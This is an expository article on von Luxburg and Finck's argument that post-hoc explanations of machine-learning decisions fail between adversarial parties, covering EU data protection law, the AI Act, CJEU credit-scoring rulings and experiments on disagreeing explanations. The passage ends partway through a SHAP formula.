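# Ulrike von Luxburg and Michèle Finck on machine learning and law

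## The collaboration and the question it took up

Ulrike von Luxburg and Michèle Finck are professors at the University of Tübingen in Germany. Von Luxburg is a computer scientist who works on the theory of machine learning, in which programs derive rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Finck is a legal scholar who holds the university's chair for law and artificial intelligence. Their common subject is the explanation of automated decisions. When a bank or an employer uses a learned rule to make a decision about someone, European law gives that person certain rights to information, chiefly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers automated decisions about people, and the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which covers AI systems by their level of risk. Computer scientists have written algorithms that generate explanations of such decisions.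 Von Luxburg and Finck asked whether these algorithms can serve the law's purposes.

Von Luxburg and Finck wrote *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) with Sebastian Bordt, a machine learning researcher from von Luxburg's group, and the philosopher Eric Raidl. They argue that post-hoc explanation algorithms fail wherever the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposed interests. It is the only paper that Finck and von Luxburg have written together.

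### Two researchers and one joint paper

Von Luxburg describes her research as theoretical work that looks for the hidden assumptions in machine learning algorithms, proves guarantees for some and proves that others fail systematically. For many years her main subject was clustering, the sorting of data into groups that nobody has labelled in advance. She wrote a widely known tutorial on one family of clustering methods in 2007 and, with Williamson and Guyon, the 2012 paper "Clustering: Science or Art?". Two groupings of the same data can both be reasonable, with no fact to settle which is right. Bordt and colleagues later compared asking which of two computed explanations is "more correct" to asking the same of two clusterings. By 2020 von Luxburg had turned to explanation algorithms, writing a theoretical analysis of LIME, one of the most popular, with Damien Garreau.

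Finck came to Tübingen on 1 July 2021. The Carl Zeiss Foundation's *Endowed professorship for the law of artificial intelligence* gives the budget of her chair as just under three million euros, running to September 2031. She had earned a doctorate in European law at Oxford in 2015 and, from 2017, worked on data protection law, blockchain and AI at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition. In 2019 she published an article on smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, as a form of automated decision-making under the GDPR. The institute's notice of her appointment, *Michèle Finck Appointed Professor of Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), mentions a plan for close collaboration with Tübingen's machine learning cluster, a large research consortium that von Luxburg now coordinates with Philipp Berens.

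A version of the joint paper was public in January 2022, about half a year after Finck arrived, and the final version appeared that June at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) in Seoul. European legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, and the four authors asked them for clearer wording on what the law would require.

A month later they restated the case for a general audience in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Should it explain itself?* (Raidl, Bordt and colleagues, 2022). The essay starts with a bank manager who turns down a loan and a customer who feels entitled to ask why and expects an answer that will help her improve the application or try elsewhere. Most of the essay follows the paper, but its conclusion is a little narrower. It concerns "current explanation algorithms", which leaves room for better ones, whereas the paper holds that the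 ambiguity of such explanations cannot be resolved in principle. Examples are enough to support the essay's claim, but the paper needs an argument that also covers algorithms not yet written.

Apart from the paper and the essay, the two have mostly worked on explanation separately. The University of Tübingen's *Publications* page for Finck lists a 2022 article with Melanie Fink on the duty of public administrations to give reasons when they automate decisions, and a 2026 commentary on the whole AI Act. Von Luxburg presented the joint paper's argument on her own. In her 2023 talk at New York University, *Explainability and Regulation*, she made the case against post-hoc explanations, then turned to a theoretical analysis of one class of explanation algorithms that might still allow formal guarantees. The programme of a 2023 conference at the University of Stuttgart includes the same abstract.

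Their teaching follows the same division. Von Luxburg taught the *Seminar Explainable Machine Learning* at the University of Tübingen in the summer of 2024 with Bordt and three other members of her group. It covered the standard methods and the conditions under which they achieve their goal. More than fifty people registered for about twenty places. Finck's chair runs an annual summer school for doctoral students in AI and law, held for the third time in June 2026. The pair's known joint work consists of one paper, one essay, an institute and a conference, and includes no jointly taught course.

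### The institute

The collaboration continues through the CZS Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Law, named after the Carl Zeiss Foundation (Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung). Von Luxburg and Finck coordinate it with Stefan Thomas of the law faculty, who has lectured on algorithmic collusion in antitrust law. According to the University of Tübingen's project record, *CZS – Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Law*, the project runs from January 2024 to December 2031 and was set up because lawyers and computer scientists know they need each other, but do research so differently that joint work is hard to keep up. Eight years of funding is one way to address this, since a research programme, unlike a single conference paper, needs people whose job is to work on it.

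Two of those people lead independent research groups. Kristof Meding runs the one on computational law. He trained in physics and machine learning and worked for the data protection authority of the state of Baden-Württemberg. He also holds a law degree and has passed the first German state examination in law. The University of Tübingen's *Computational Law Lab* describes two lines of work. One uses machine learning to study law, for instance to check whether programs that predict court rulings pick up legal reasoning or only biases in their data. The other starts from regulation. The GDPR and the AI Act call for fairness and transparency, but computer scientists have many competing definitions of fairness and many ways to explain a decision, so someone has to work out which of them would satisfy the law.

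Alina Wernick, a lawyer who previously studied the human rights risks of smart cities at the University of Helsinki, leads the other group. According to the University of Tübingen's *Law, AI and Society*, her group looks for blind spots in AI regulation, including rules that nobody can enforce and rules that no longer fit the science or industry they govern.

The groups' papers so far deal mostly with the AI Act. Meding's *It's complicated* (2025) is about how algorithmic fairness relates to the Act's provisions on discrimination, and he thanks Finck in the acknowledgements for detailed comments. He and Wernick argue in *Position* (2025) that the Act's exemptions for research can conflict with the publication norms of the big AI conferences. Meding also co-wrote *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) with researchers from Maastricht, on what the Act's accuracy requirement means for developers.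 Von Luxburg lists two preprints from 2026 that she wrote with Meding and others, one on measuring a model's performance for an individual person and one on tying explanation algorithms to real-world use. Finck is not an author of either. Since 2022, the two founders' research seems to have been combined less in papers they wrote together than in the work of the people around them, especially Meding.

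Von Luxburg and Finck organised a conference together with Thomas, Wernick and Meding, according to Meding's (2025) call for contributions, *CfP: Tübingen Conference for AI and Law*. It took place on 5 and 6 November 2025 and was the inaugural one, according to the news page of Finck's chair at the University of Tübingen. Speakers had to make themselves understood to people from both fields. Neither von Luxburg nor Finck was among the announced keynote speakers, but Solon Barocas was. The 2022 paper cites his work on the hidden assumptions behind counterfactual explanations.

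In 2026 the institute and Finck each gained an advisory role in the enforcement of the AI Act. The university announced both appointments on 2 July in *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026). They date from 1 June, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Finck sits on the Scientific Panel in her own right, as one of 60 independent experts with two-year terms. The panel advises the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose models rather than credit decisions. Its advice that a model poses a systemic risk can lead to restrictions on the model or its withdrawal from the EU market. Meding represents the institute on the Advisory Forum, a broader body with members from industry, civil society and universities. The Forum has 174 members, according to MLex's *EU appoints expert panels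 for AI Act enforcement* (2026). The appointments let Tübingen's researchers advise on the Act as a whole, but they do not show that the Commission has adopted the 2022 paper's view of explanations.

### One refused loan

The paper's argument depends on a few technical terms, which one case can introduce. Mr. Smith, who appears in the paper's example sentences, applies to a bank for a loan, and the bank's system rejects his application.

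The system represents Mr. Smith as a row in a table, with one number for each property, such as age, income or existing debts. Computer scientists call each property a feature and write the whole row as *x*. Real systems use dozens or hundreds of features. The **decision function**, *f*, turns that row into an output, *y* = *f*(*x*), which may be a yes or no, or a risk score that the bank converts into a yes or no. A learning algorithm, not a person at the bank, produced *f* from training data, which consists of past cases paired with their known outcomes, by searching for a function that matches those outcomes well. The paper's technical discussion covers only systems of this kind, which learn from labelled examples in table form, so its evidence may not apply to other systems.

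If *f* is complicated enough, it is a **black box**, meaning that a person cannot follow how the inputs lead to the output. The term can mislead because it suggests secrecy, but the problem is the function's complexity, which publishing it would not change. The bank's engineers may have every line of code and every parameter and still be unable to say why Mr. Smith was turned down.

One of two ways to respond is to use an **inherently interpretable model**, which is simple enough to read directly. Suppose the bank gave one point for every 10,000 euros of yearly income, took away two points for every missed repayment, and lent to anyone with at least two points. Mr. Smith earns 30,000 euros and has missed one repayment, so he can work out for himself that he has one point and doesn't qualify for a loan.

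The other way is to keep the black box and add a **post-hoc explanation**, which a separate algorithm computes after the decision. This algorithm, *E*, takes Mr. Smith's data and the decision and returns an explanation, *E*(*x*, *y*). It can query *f*, and some versions also use the training data. Since no general method exists for summarising everything a black box does, these explanations are usually **local**, meaning they cover only this one decision about this one person. They appeal to banks because they work, at least in principle, with any model, however complex, and do not require the bank to disclose it. Some researchers have therefore proposed them as a way to comply with the law.

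Local explanations come in two main forms. A **feature attribution** gives each feature a number for its share in the decision. It might show, for example, that Mr. Smith's low income was relevant to the refusal. The best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME examines how the output changes when the inputs move slightly away from Mr. Smith's values. SHAP compares his result with those of a reference population and divides the difference among the features.

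A **counterfactual explanation** states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. The algorithm searches for a point *x*′ close to *x* where the decision *f*(*x*′) differs from *f*(*x*), and reports the gap between the two points. In the paper's example, Mr. Smith would have received the loan if his income had been 10,000 euros higher. This seems to be the more useful form for an applicant because it reads like advice.

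Under the made-up points rule, Mr. Smith would have received the loan with an extra 10,000 euros in income, because that would have lifted him to two points. He would also have received it without the missed repayment. Both explanations are true, but which one he receives could matter if the missed repayment is an error in the bank's records. The explanation about repayments would give him something to dispute, while the one about income would lead him to look for a better-paid job. If he had the points table, he could work out the other explanation himself, but with a black box he has only the one he receives.

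Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism would not apply to inherently interpretable models. They present this only as an expectation because they knew of no research on the use of such models between parties with opposed interests.

### Whose explanation it is

The paper distinguishes five roles, which determine who chooses the explanation. The **creator**, in this case the bank, builds the system and uses it to make decisions. The **decision subject** is Mr. Smith. The **explanation provider** gives the explanation and is normally also the creator, so the bank explains its own refusal. The **explanation recipient** may be Mr. Smith or an **examiner**, an outside party who investigates the decisions or the explanations on his behalf. The paper treats the firm that develops a system and the firm that uses it as a single creator because their interests typically align. This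 is a simplification for a bank that buys its scoring model from a supplier, though the two firms may look much the same to Mr. Smith.

After setting out the roles, the paper draws the distinction that the rest of its argument depends on. In a **cooperative context**, all parties want the same thing from an explanation. The clearest case is developers looking for errors in their own model, and another is scientists exploring data. The paper contrasts the loan example with medical diagnosis. A company that builds a system for detecting skin cancer works closely with the doctors who will use it, and it benefits from giving them the most helpful explanations it can. Raidl and colleagues add that the patient also wants the cancer found early and for plausible reasons. If one explanation method gives the doctors a poor understanding, everyone involved has a reason to try another.

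In an **adversarial context**, the parties' interests conflict. Mr. Smith wants the loan, and if he suspects discrimination, he wants grounds to challenge the refusal. The bank knows that he may use whatever it tells him against it, so it has an incentive to give an explanation that makes the decision hard to contest. It can do this without lying if it is free to choose among several defensible explanations, as with the income and the missed repayment.

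Whether a context is cooperative or adversarial depends on the situation, not the technology, and it can change. The authors count medical diagnosis as cooperative only "to a degree". A patient who sues a hospital over a missed tumour is in roughly the same position as Mr. Smith with the bank, even if the software hasn't changed since the diagnosis. Interests can also partly overlap, since a bank wants to find customers who will repay. The authors hold that most situations in which people ask for explanations are adversarial, and they point to university admissions, job applications, bail and sentencing. These examples are persuasive, but they give no count to show that most situations are like this.

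The distinction does explain why two groups of experts could misunderstand each other. In much of the machine learning literature on explanations, researchers assume, usually without saying so, that the explanation is for a developer who wants to understand a model. Legal writers mostly have someone like Mr. Smith in mind. A method that works well for the developer can be worthless to Mr. Smith.

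The four authors conclude from this that post-hoc explanations cannot achieve the law's objectives in adversarial contexts, because a complex model allows many plausible explanations of the same decision and no single one is true. The provider can therefore pick whichever suits her. An examiner with enough access to check the explanations would do better to ignore them and test the decision function directly.

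## What European law asks of an explanation

In 2022 lawyers disagreed about whether European law required explanations of automated decisions. Bordt and colleagues examined the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act, which was still a draft. They found that neither contained a general duty to explain, so they based their argument on what explanations are supposed to achieve.

### "Meaningful information" in the GDPR

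Three articles of the GDPR require a company that makes automated decisions about people to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to tell them the significance and likely consequences of those decisions for them. Article 13 applies when the company collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. Article 15 lets the person ask for the same information at any time.

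When Mr. Smith fills in his loan application, the bank has not decided anything yet, so it can only describe how its system works in general. If he asks under Article 15 after the refusal, the bank has a decision to explain. Bordt and colleagues point out that Article 15 may therefore require more than the other two articles, even though the wording is the same, but they leave the question open.

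Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, if they have legal effects or affect someone about as seriously. A company may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can contest the decision, state her own view and demand that a human step in. The right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears in Recital 71, not in the article itself. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals do not have the same binding force.

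Scholars argued for years over whether these rules created a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi denied it in 2017, while others found such a right in the words "meaningful information". The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, took a position between the two. Its guidance said that a company should find "simple ways" to tell people the rationale or the criteria behind a decision. The company need not disclose the full algorithm, but it should tell people enough to understand the reasons. A bank that uses a points table can easily give an explanation that is both simple and sufficient, but it is hard to see what such an explanation would be for a black box that uses hundreds of features. Bordt and colleagues complain that the guidance leaves much unclear.

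### The draft AI Act

Article 13 of the draft AI Act applied to high-risk systems, a category that included many uses in education and employment. It required such systems to be transparent enough "to enable users to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". "Users" meant the organisations that deploy a system, so in the loan example the article would have helped the bank understand its own software but given Mr. Smith nothing directly. The draft also required human oversight and instructions for use, with information on accuracy and risks. A recital called for transparency only to a "certain degree". For most other systems, the draft at most required organisations to disclose that they were using AI, not how it worked.

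Bordt and colleagues therefore called it a "persistent myth" that EU law requires every AI-based decision to be explainable. They saw two ways to read the passages that come closest to requiring this. Explainability could be a duty in itself, in which case a bank owes an explanation whether or not it helps anyone. Or it could be one means to transparency, in which case the bank could meet its obligations in other ways, perhaps through documentation, and nobody would need to insist on explanations that achieve nothing. They thought both the AI Act and the GDPR could be read the second way. They asked legislators to settle the question for the AI Act and expected the EU's highest court to settle it for the GDPR.

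They did not want the strictest reading to be adopted. If companies had to be able to trace everything a system did with its input, nobody could use a black box for any high-risk purpose, including in medical devices, and the authors feared that this would hold back useful innovation. They were hostile to post-hoc explanations but did not call for a general ban on the models being explained.

### Why the purposes require truth

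Because the wording of the law did not settle what it required, the authors turned to its purposes. They took two from the philosophical literature and found both in the EU's legal texts and policy papers. One is to build trust, and the EU's expert group on AI described explainability as a way to do so. The other is to enable action. A person who knows why a bank refused her application can contest the decision, or change something and do better next time, which computer scientists call recourse.

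Some legal scholars, including Mireille Hildebrandt, whom the paper quotes, hold that data protection law requires a justification of the decision rather than an account of how the machine reached it. A bank might accurately explain that Mr. Smith's postal code lowered his score and still have to justify using postal codes. But he cannot demand that justification unless he knows that his postal code counted, so even on this view he needs accurate information.

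Bordt and colleagues conclude that an explanation must be true to serve any of these purposes. Suppose the bank tells Mr. Smith that it refused him because of his income, when the system based the decision on his postal code. He will look for a better-paid job, and the bank may well refuse him again. He will have no reason to suspect discrimination, and if the bank's answer leads him to trust it, his trust will be misplaced.

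This step is sound but incomplete, because recourse and contesting a decision require different things from an explanation. For recourse, one true statement about what to change can be enough, even if other changes would also have worked. To contest the decision, Mr. Smith also needs the bank to disclose the ground on which he could challenge it, such as the wrongly recorded repayment. The paper mostly discusses whether explanations are "true or correct", but its argument also depends on who chooses what they include.

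The authors then ask why the bank would tell the truth. People usually come to trust an expert such as a doctor over time, as her explanations prove right or other doctors confirm them. A doctor who misled her patients would eventually lose them. This works only if someone can test the explanations and the two sides keep dealing with each other. Mr. Smith's dealings with the bank end after one letter, when he takes his business elsewhere.

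The reasoning can be written as an inequality, although von Luxburg and Finck do not do so. Suppose a misleading explanation saves the bank *G* by avoiding a dispute, somebody detects it with probability *p*, and the bank loses *L* if that happens. The bank has an incentive to be honest only if *pL* > *G*. If nobody can test the explanation, *p* is close to zero. If the bank will never see Mr. Smith again, losing his trust adds almost nothing to *L*. Either problem can be enough to remove the incentive.

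The exchange happens once for Mr. Smith, but the bank explains thousands of refusals, its applicants can compare notes, and a regulator can fine it. Lawmakers can make *L* as large as they like, but a fine deters no one if *p* is zero, so fines work only if an outsider could show that an explanation was misleading. According to the technical half of the paper, an outsider generally could not. If that is right, a duty to explain would produce what Edwards and Veale, also quoted in the paper, call a "transparency fallacy", in which companies appear to comply and the applicant gains nothing.

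### Two judgments on credit scores

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since decided two cases that bear directly on the paper's reading of the GDPR.

One case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it. The German court had found that banks refuse almost every applicant whose score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would not have to give the applicant information about the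 score, and the bank generally doesn't have that information.

The ruling also covers a case where two firms are involved, while the paper considers only a single "creator". SCHUFA and the lender could each have said that the other was responsible for explaining the score. The court put that duty on SCHUFA, the firm that knows how the score is produced.

The other case was about what the applicant must be told. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked for the logic behind it, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had apparently rated her as not creditworthy. A court in Vienna saw clear signs that the information was false.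 Its expert thought she should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the other information.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a form that the person can understand, however complex the system is. A complicated formula does not meet this requirement, and neither does a detailed list of every step.

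The paper's statement that the GDPR contains no general right to an explanation is still narrowly correct, because the right covers only automated decisions that fall under Article 22. But the question the paper left open now has a clear answer, which favours the applicant more than the paper's cautious reading did. Recital 71 also mattered more than its weak legal force suggested, because the judges used it to interpret a binding article.

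Their account of the law's purposes proved more accurate. According to the CJEU, the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people state their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. The judges did not mention helping people to do better next time. The paper had found that the law presupposes that explanations are true, and the judges made this an explicit requirement by requiring an account of what the company "actually applied".

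One paragraph of the judgment seems to conflict with the 2022 paper. The judges wrote that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which the 2022 paper argues is unsuitable between opponents. The judges presented this as one possibility for profiling of this kind, without requiring it or approving it for every case. They also did not specify which variations a company must report. Under the points rule from the loan example, the bank could tell Mr. Smith about the effect of his income and leave out the missed repayment. A strict court might ask for the effect of every item of data, which would limit the bank's choice in a small model. But with hundreds of features that affect one another, there would be no obvious point at which to stop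 listing variations.

The Vienna court had also asked whether the customer must be able to verify that the explanation is accurate. On accuracy, the judges discussed her ability to check her own personal data, which a different part of Article 15 guarantees. They did hold that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the actual result differed from the one it had sent her. But she could notice the discrepancy only because she had been refused despite a good score. If the company had sent her a bad score with a plausible but misleading explanation, she would have had no discrepancy to point to.

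A company that invokes trade secrets must now give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. This scrutiny by someone other than the applicant could raise *p* in the inequality, but the judges asked the authority to weigh interests, not to test whether the explanation is right. The case does show a company and a customer with opposed interests, and an account of a decision that apparently did not match the decision. It does not show that the technical half of the paper is correct, since nothing in the judgment indicates that Dun & Bradstreet used a post-hoc explanation algorithm.

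### The AI Act as adopted

Legislators did not clarify Article 13 as the four authors had asked. The adopted version still requires that those who deploy a high-risk system can interpret its output. After Parliament adopted the Act, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) wrote in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* that the meaning of "sufficiently" transparent was still vague, and hoped technical standards would provide the details.

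The European Union's AI Act creates an explicit right to an explanation, which makes explanation a duty in itself for the systems it covers and not only one route to transparency. Under *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from an organisation that made a decision about her using a high-risk system. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, and applies if she considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it is not limited to fully automated decisions.

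Article 86 requires the organisation to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This duty is fairly modest, since a bank might comply by saying that the score carried a lot of weight and that the applicant's income was low, without revealing much about the decision function. The article also applies only where no other EU law already grants the right. After the 2025 judgment, an applicant whom a machine rejected without human involvement would turn to the GDPR first. Finck's 2026 commentary on the Act, written without von Luxburg, covers provisions that were available only in draft when the two wrote their joint paper.

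Much of the Act does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended it through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. The duties for high-risk systems, including Article 13, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. For credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III, they now apply from 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. So there is still no agreed technical account of what Article 13 requires, more than four years after the paper criticized the lack of one. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, also criticizes the delay in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calling the changes "more cosmetic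 than real" and arguing that the EU has only gained time.

The amendment does not change Article 86, and obligations it does not address keep their original dates, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The right to an explanation has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But it applies only if a system counts as high-risk, and the rules that classify systems have been postponed to December 2027, so it is doubtful whether a refused applicant can rely on Article 86 today. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems in use before that December date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank that keeps its old model may remain outside Article 86 for years.

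The GDPR has not changed. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* as an attempt to cut compliance costs for business. One amendment would loosen Article 22 by letting a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Three-way talks with the Parliament and the Commission come next, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Until those talks produce a new law, both judgments apply as they stand.

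### Different laws, different explanations

Bordt and colleagues sort explanations by whether the two sides want the same thing. Fresz and colleagues, who are computer scientists and lawyers, sort them by area of law and conclude that each area needs explanations with different properties. They consider seventeen, including how closely an explanation matches the model, how long it is and whether someone can store it for later examination. A refused applicant wants to know the reasons in her own case, so she needs a local explanation. If the safety of a whole product is in question, an account of the entire model may be more useful. A company director who relies on an AI system's recommendation remains responsible for the decision, and may have to compensate the company if he did not take enough care. He needs an explanation that lets him check whether the recommendation is plausible.

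This usefully qualifies the paper's title, because an explanation that is worthless to Mr. Smith may still serve the law well elsewhere. The director wants to find mistakes before they cost him money, so his situation is largely cooperative. But it can become adversarial within the same area of law. If the company later sues him, he will present the stored explanation in his own defence, and he will then have good reason to prefer one that makes him look good.

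Fresz and colleagues concentrate on relations between private parties. Finck's 2022 article with the legal scholar Melanie Fink deals with public administrations, which have a separate duty to give reasons for their decisions. For the EU's own institutions, that duty is part of the Charter of Fundamental Rights and applies whether or not they used a computer. The reasons are the grounds on which an authority acted, so the duty is closer to Hildebrandt's justification than to a feature attribution. The stakes also differ, as the joint paper notes, because a customer who dislikes a bank's answer can try another bank, but nobody can choose a different tax office.

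The two groups largely agree about correctness, meaning how faithfully an explanation reflects the model. Fresz and colleagues find that current methods do not fully meet the law's requirements, and they single out correctness, which LIME and SHAP do not guarantee. Bordt and colleagues regard this as a permanent obstacle in adversarial contexts, whereas Fresz and colleagues treat it as an open research problem. For now, they suggest running several explanation methods on the same decision and taking agreement between them as a sign that the explanations are correct. They concede that there is no established way to decide between the methods when they disagree.

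## Experiments in which one decision gets many explanations

Fresz and colleagues treat conflicting explanations as a problem that research may yet solve. Bordt and colleagues argue that better methods cannot resolve the conflict for a complex model, because its decision has no single true reason.

They also argue that an explanation can miss a cause that the data leave out. Suppose a patient is ill because he smokes, but his records contain only his age, blood pressure and similar values. An explanation algorithm might give his age as the cause, since it has no feature for smoking. It can only report geometric facts about the decision function, such as how close the patient's point lies to the boundary where the decision changes, or how steeply the output rises around that point. This limits explanations even when everyone wants the truth. But the example is about the cause of the illness,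 and it doesn't yet show that the model's decision lacks a true reason, since the model may well have relied on age.

Von Luxburg and Finck then turn to the function itself. Mr. Smith might ask whether his income or his postal code decided his application. The bank could measure how fast the score changes with each value, compare him with other applicants, retrain the model without one of the features, or check how much each value would have to change to reverse the decision. These methods are all reasonable, but they can give different answers. Anyone with the code and his data can repeat the calculation that produced his score. But a person needs a summary of that calculation, and mathematics does not determine which summary is right.

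A provider therefore chooses the explanation method, its parameters, the decision function, and the reference data that some methods compare the applicant with. The paper tests most of these choices on small public datasets.

### The method and its parameters

The Adult-Income dataset contains records from the 1994 US census, with twelve features per person, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. The experiment used a gradient boosted tree, a common type of black box that adds up many small decision trees. Its predictions were correct for about 87% of the people in the test set. The experiment then applied four explanation methods to the same prediction about one person: LIME, two versions of SHAP, and DiCE, a counterfactual method used here to score features. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, while DiCE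 ranked capital gains first.

The paper presents these results as bar charts and does not measure how much they differ. The authors chose the published example from the first six people in the test set and show all six in an appendix, so they did not search thousands of records for an extreme case. They also say that the explanations do not always differ so sharply. On Californian census data with eight features, SHAP and LIME partly agreed about one person, and the authors ask the reader whether the two charts are similar or different.

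Krishna and colleagues did measure the disagreement, in a study that came out at about the same time. According to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the study covered six methods and four tasks, and the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the features identically, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated. So the methods typically agree only a little, though the amount varies from case to case. *GRANITE* (2026) describes a way to find regions of the data where explanations agree, and if Mr. Smith falls into one, the bank gains little by switching between the methods compared there.

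Data scientists regularly run into such disagreements, and *XALIGN* (2026) recommends treating them as a source of insight into the model. That is good advice for a developer, who can compare several explanations and ask why they differ. Mr. Smith can't do this because he gets only one explanation, in a letter.

A bank that always uses counterfactual explanations can still choose which one to give. The German Credit dataset describes borrowers by twenty features and is used to predict whether each is a good or bad credit risk. With a common black-box model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every person. In a cooperative context, a long list helps the borrower find the change that is easiest for him, but a bank that expects a dispute can make the choice for him. Bordt and colleagues don't report how much the explanations differ, though, and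 if many are small variations on a few explanations, the bank has less choice than it seems.

Each method also has settings. LIME's result depends on how large a neighbourhood around the applicant it examines and how many altered copies of his data it tries. A counterfactual method looks for the closest point with a different outcome, so it needs a measure of closeness. Researchers have worked out sensible defaults for some settings. The paper has no separate experiment on these settings and relies mainly on other people's work, although the two versions of SHAP in the census example could count as two settings of one method.

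An earlier study, *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019), shows how much the number of reference points can affect an explanation. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction that people would rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. When they compared that hour with 100 others drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval for the influence of the time of day ran from −36 to 15 rentals, so they could not tell whether the time of day had raised or lowered the prediction. With the full test set, the interval shrank to between 0 and about 5. They note that the official SHAP software displays a warning if someone uses more than 100 reference points. This kind of ambiguity is the easiest to deal with because more computing removes it, but more computing would not make LIME agree with DiCE.

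### The decision function

Even if a regulator prescribed one method with fixed settings, the bank would still choose the model. The paper's next experiments test how much that choice matters.

The Diabetes dataset has ten features per patient, and the task is to predict whether the disease will progress more than it does in the median patient. A linear regression, which adds up weighted features, was right in 71% of test cases, and a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, was right in 74%. The two models made the same prediction 94% of the time. Yet for one patient on whom they agreed, SHAP produced different explanations of their predictions.

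SHAP's explanations aren't necessarily wrong here. Two models can make almost all the same yes-or-no decisions in different ways, and accurate explanations of them should then differ. The problem is that the bank chooses the model. If two models predict defaults about equally well, an examiner has little basis for objecting to either, so the bank can keep the one whose explanations suit it.

This result rests on a few charts, but a much larger study found a similar pattern. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared pairs of models that made identical predictions, with 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP explanations was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana gives the example of a defendant whom two models both rate as high-risk, one mainly because of his prior convictions and the other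 mainly because of his age.

The larger study also narrows the claim, because Thackshanaramana found that models of the same type, such as two tree-based ones, mostly agreed in their explanations, while models of different types agreed less. A linear model cannot represent an effect that depends on two features together, such as education that matters only when combined with experience, so it has to spread that effect over the features separately. Whenever the 2022 paper compares two models trained for the same task, one is linear and the other is built from trees, so disagreement is to be expected. A bank that had to use boosted trees would probably have less room to choose between explanations than these examples suggest.

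Advice to applicants depends on the model too. For a typical person in the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for a boosted tree also worked for a logistic regression (a weighted-sum model), even though both models had made the same decision about that person. An applicant who spends a year following the bank's advice could still be rejected if the bank has replaced its model in the meantime. On the Wisconsin Breast Cancer data, the researchers found many counterfactuals for a linear regression that changed only one feature. They found none for a random forest with a similar error rate, so whether a short, simple explanation exists can depend on the model.

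The same cancer dataset describes cell nuclei by thirty features, and a linear regression trained on it classified 96% of test cases correctly. The authors then trained the same kind of model on random labels, and it classified only 36% correctly, worse than guessing. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Every explanation was rescaled so that the sizes of its attributions added up to one, which hides any difference in overall strength. SHAP may also have described the useless model correctly. But Mr. Smith would not see the accuracy figures. If he has only a chart of the factors that counted, he may take it as a sign that the bank's model works well, and this experiment suggests that the chart for a model that has learned nothing can be just as convincing.

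### The reference data

Because SHAP compares the applicant with a reference population, its result depends on who is in that population.

An invented example makes this easy to check. Suppose a bank computes a risk score *f* = 2*a* + 3*b*, where *a* is 1 if the applicant changed jobs recently and *b* is 1 if he has missed a repayment. Mr. Smith has done both, so his score is 5. For a linear model whose features are independent of one another, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, give a simple formula. Each feature's attribution is its weight times the distance between the applicant's value and the reference average:

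*φ*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − average of *x*ᵢ)
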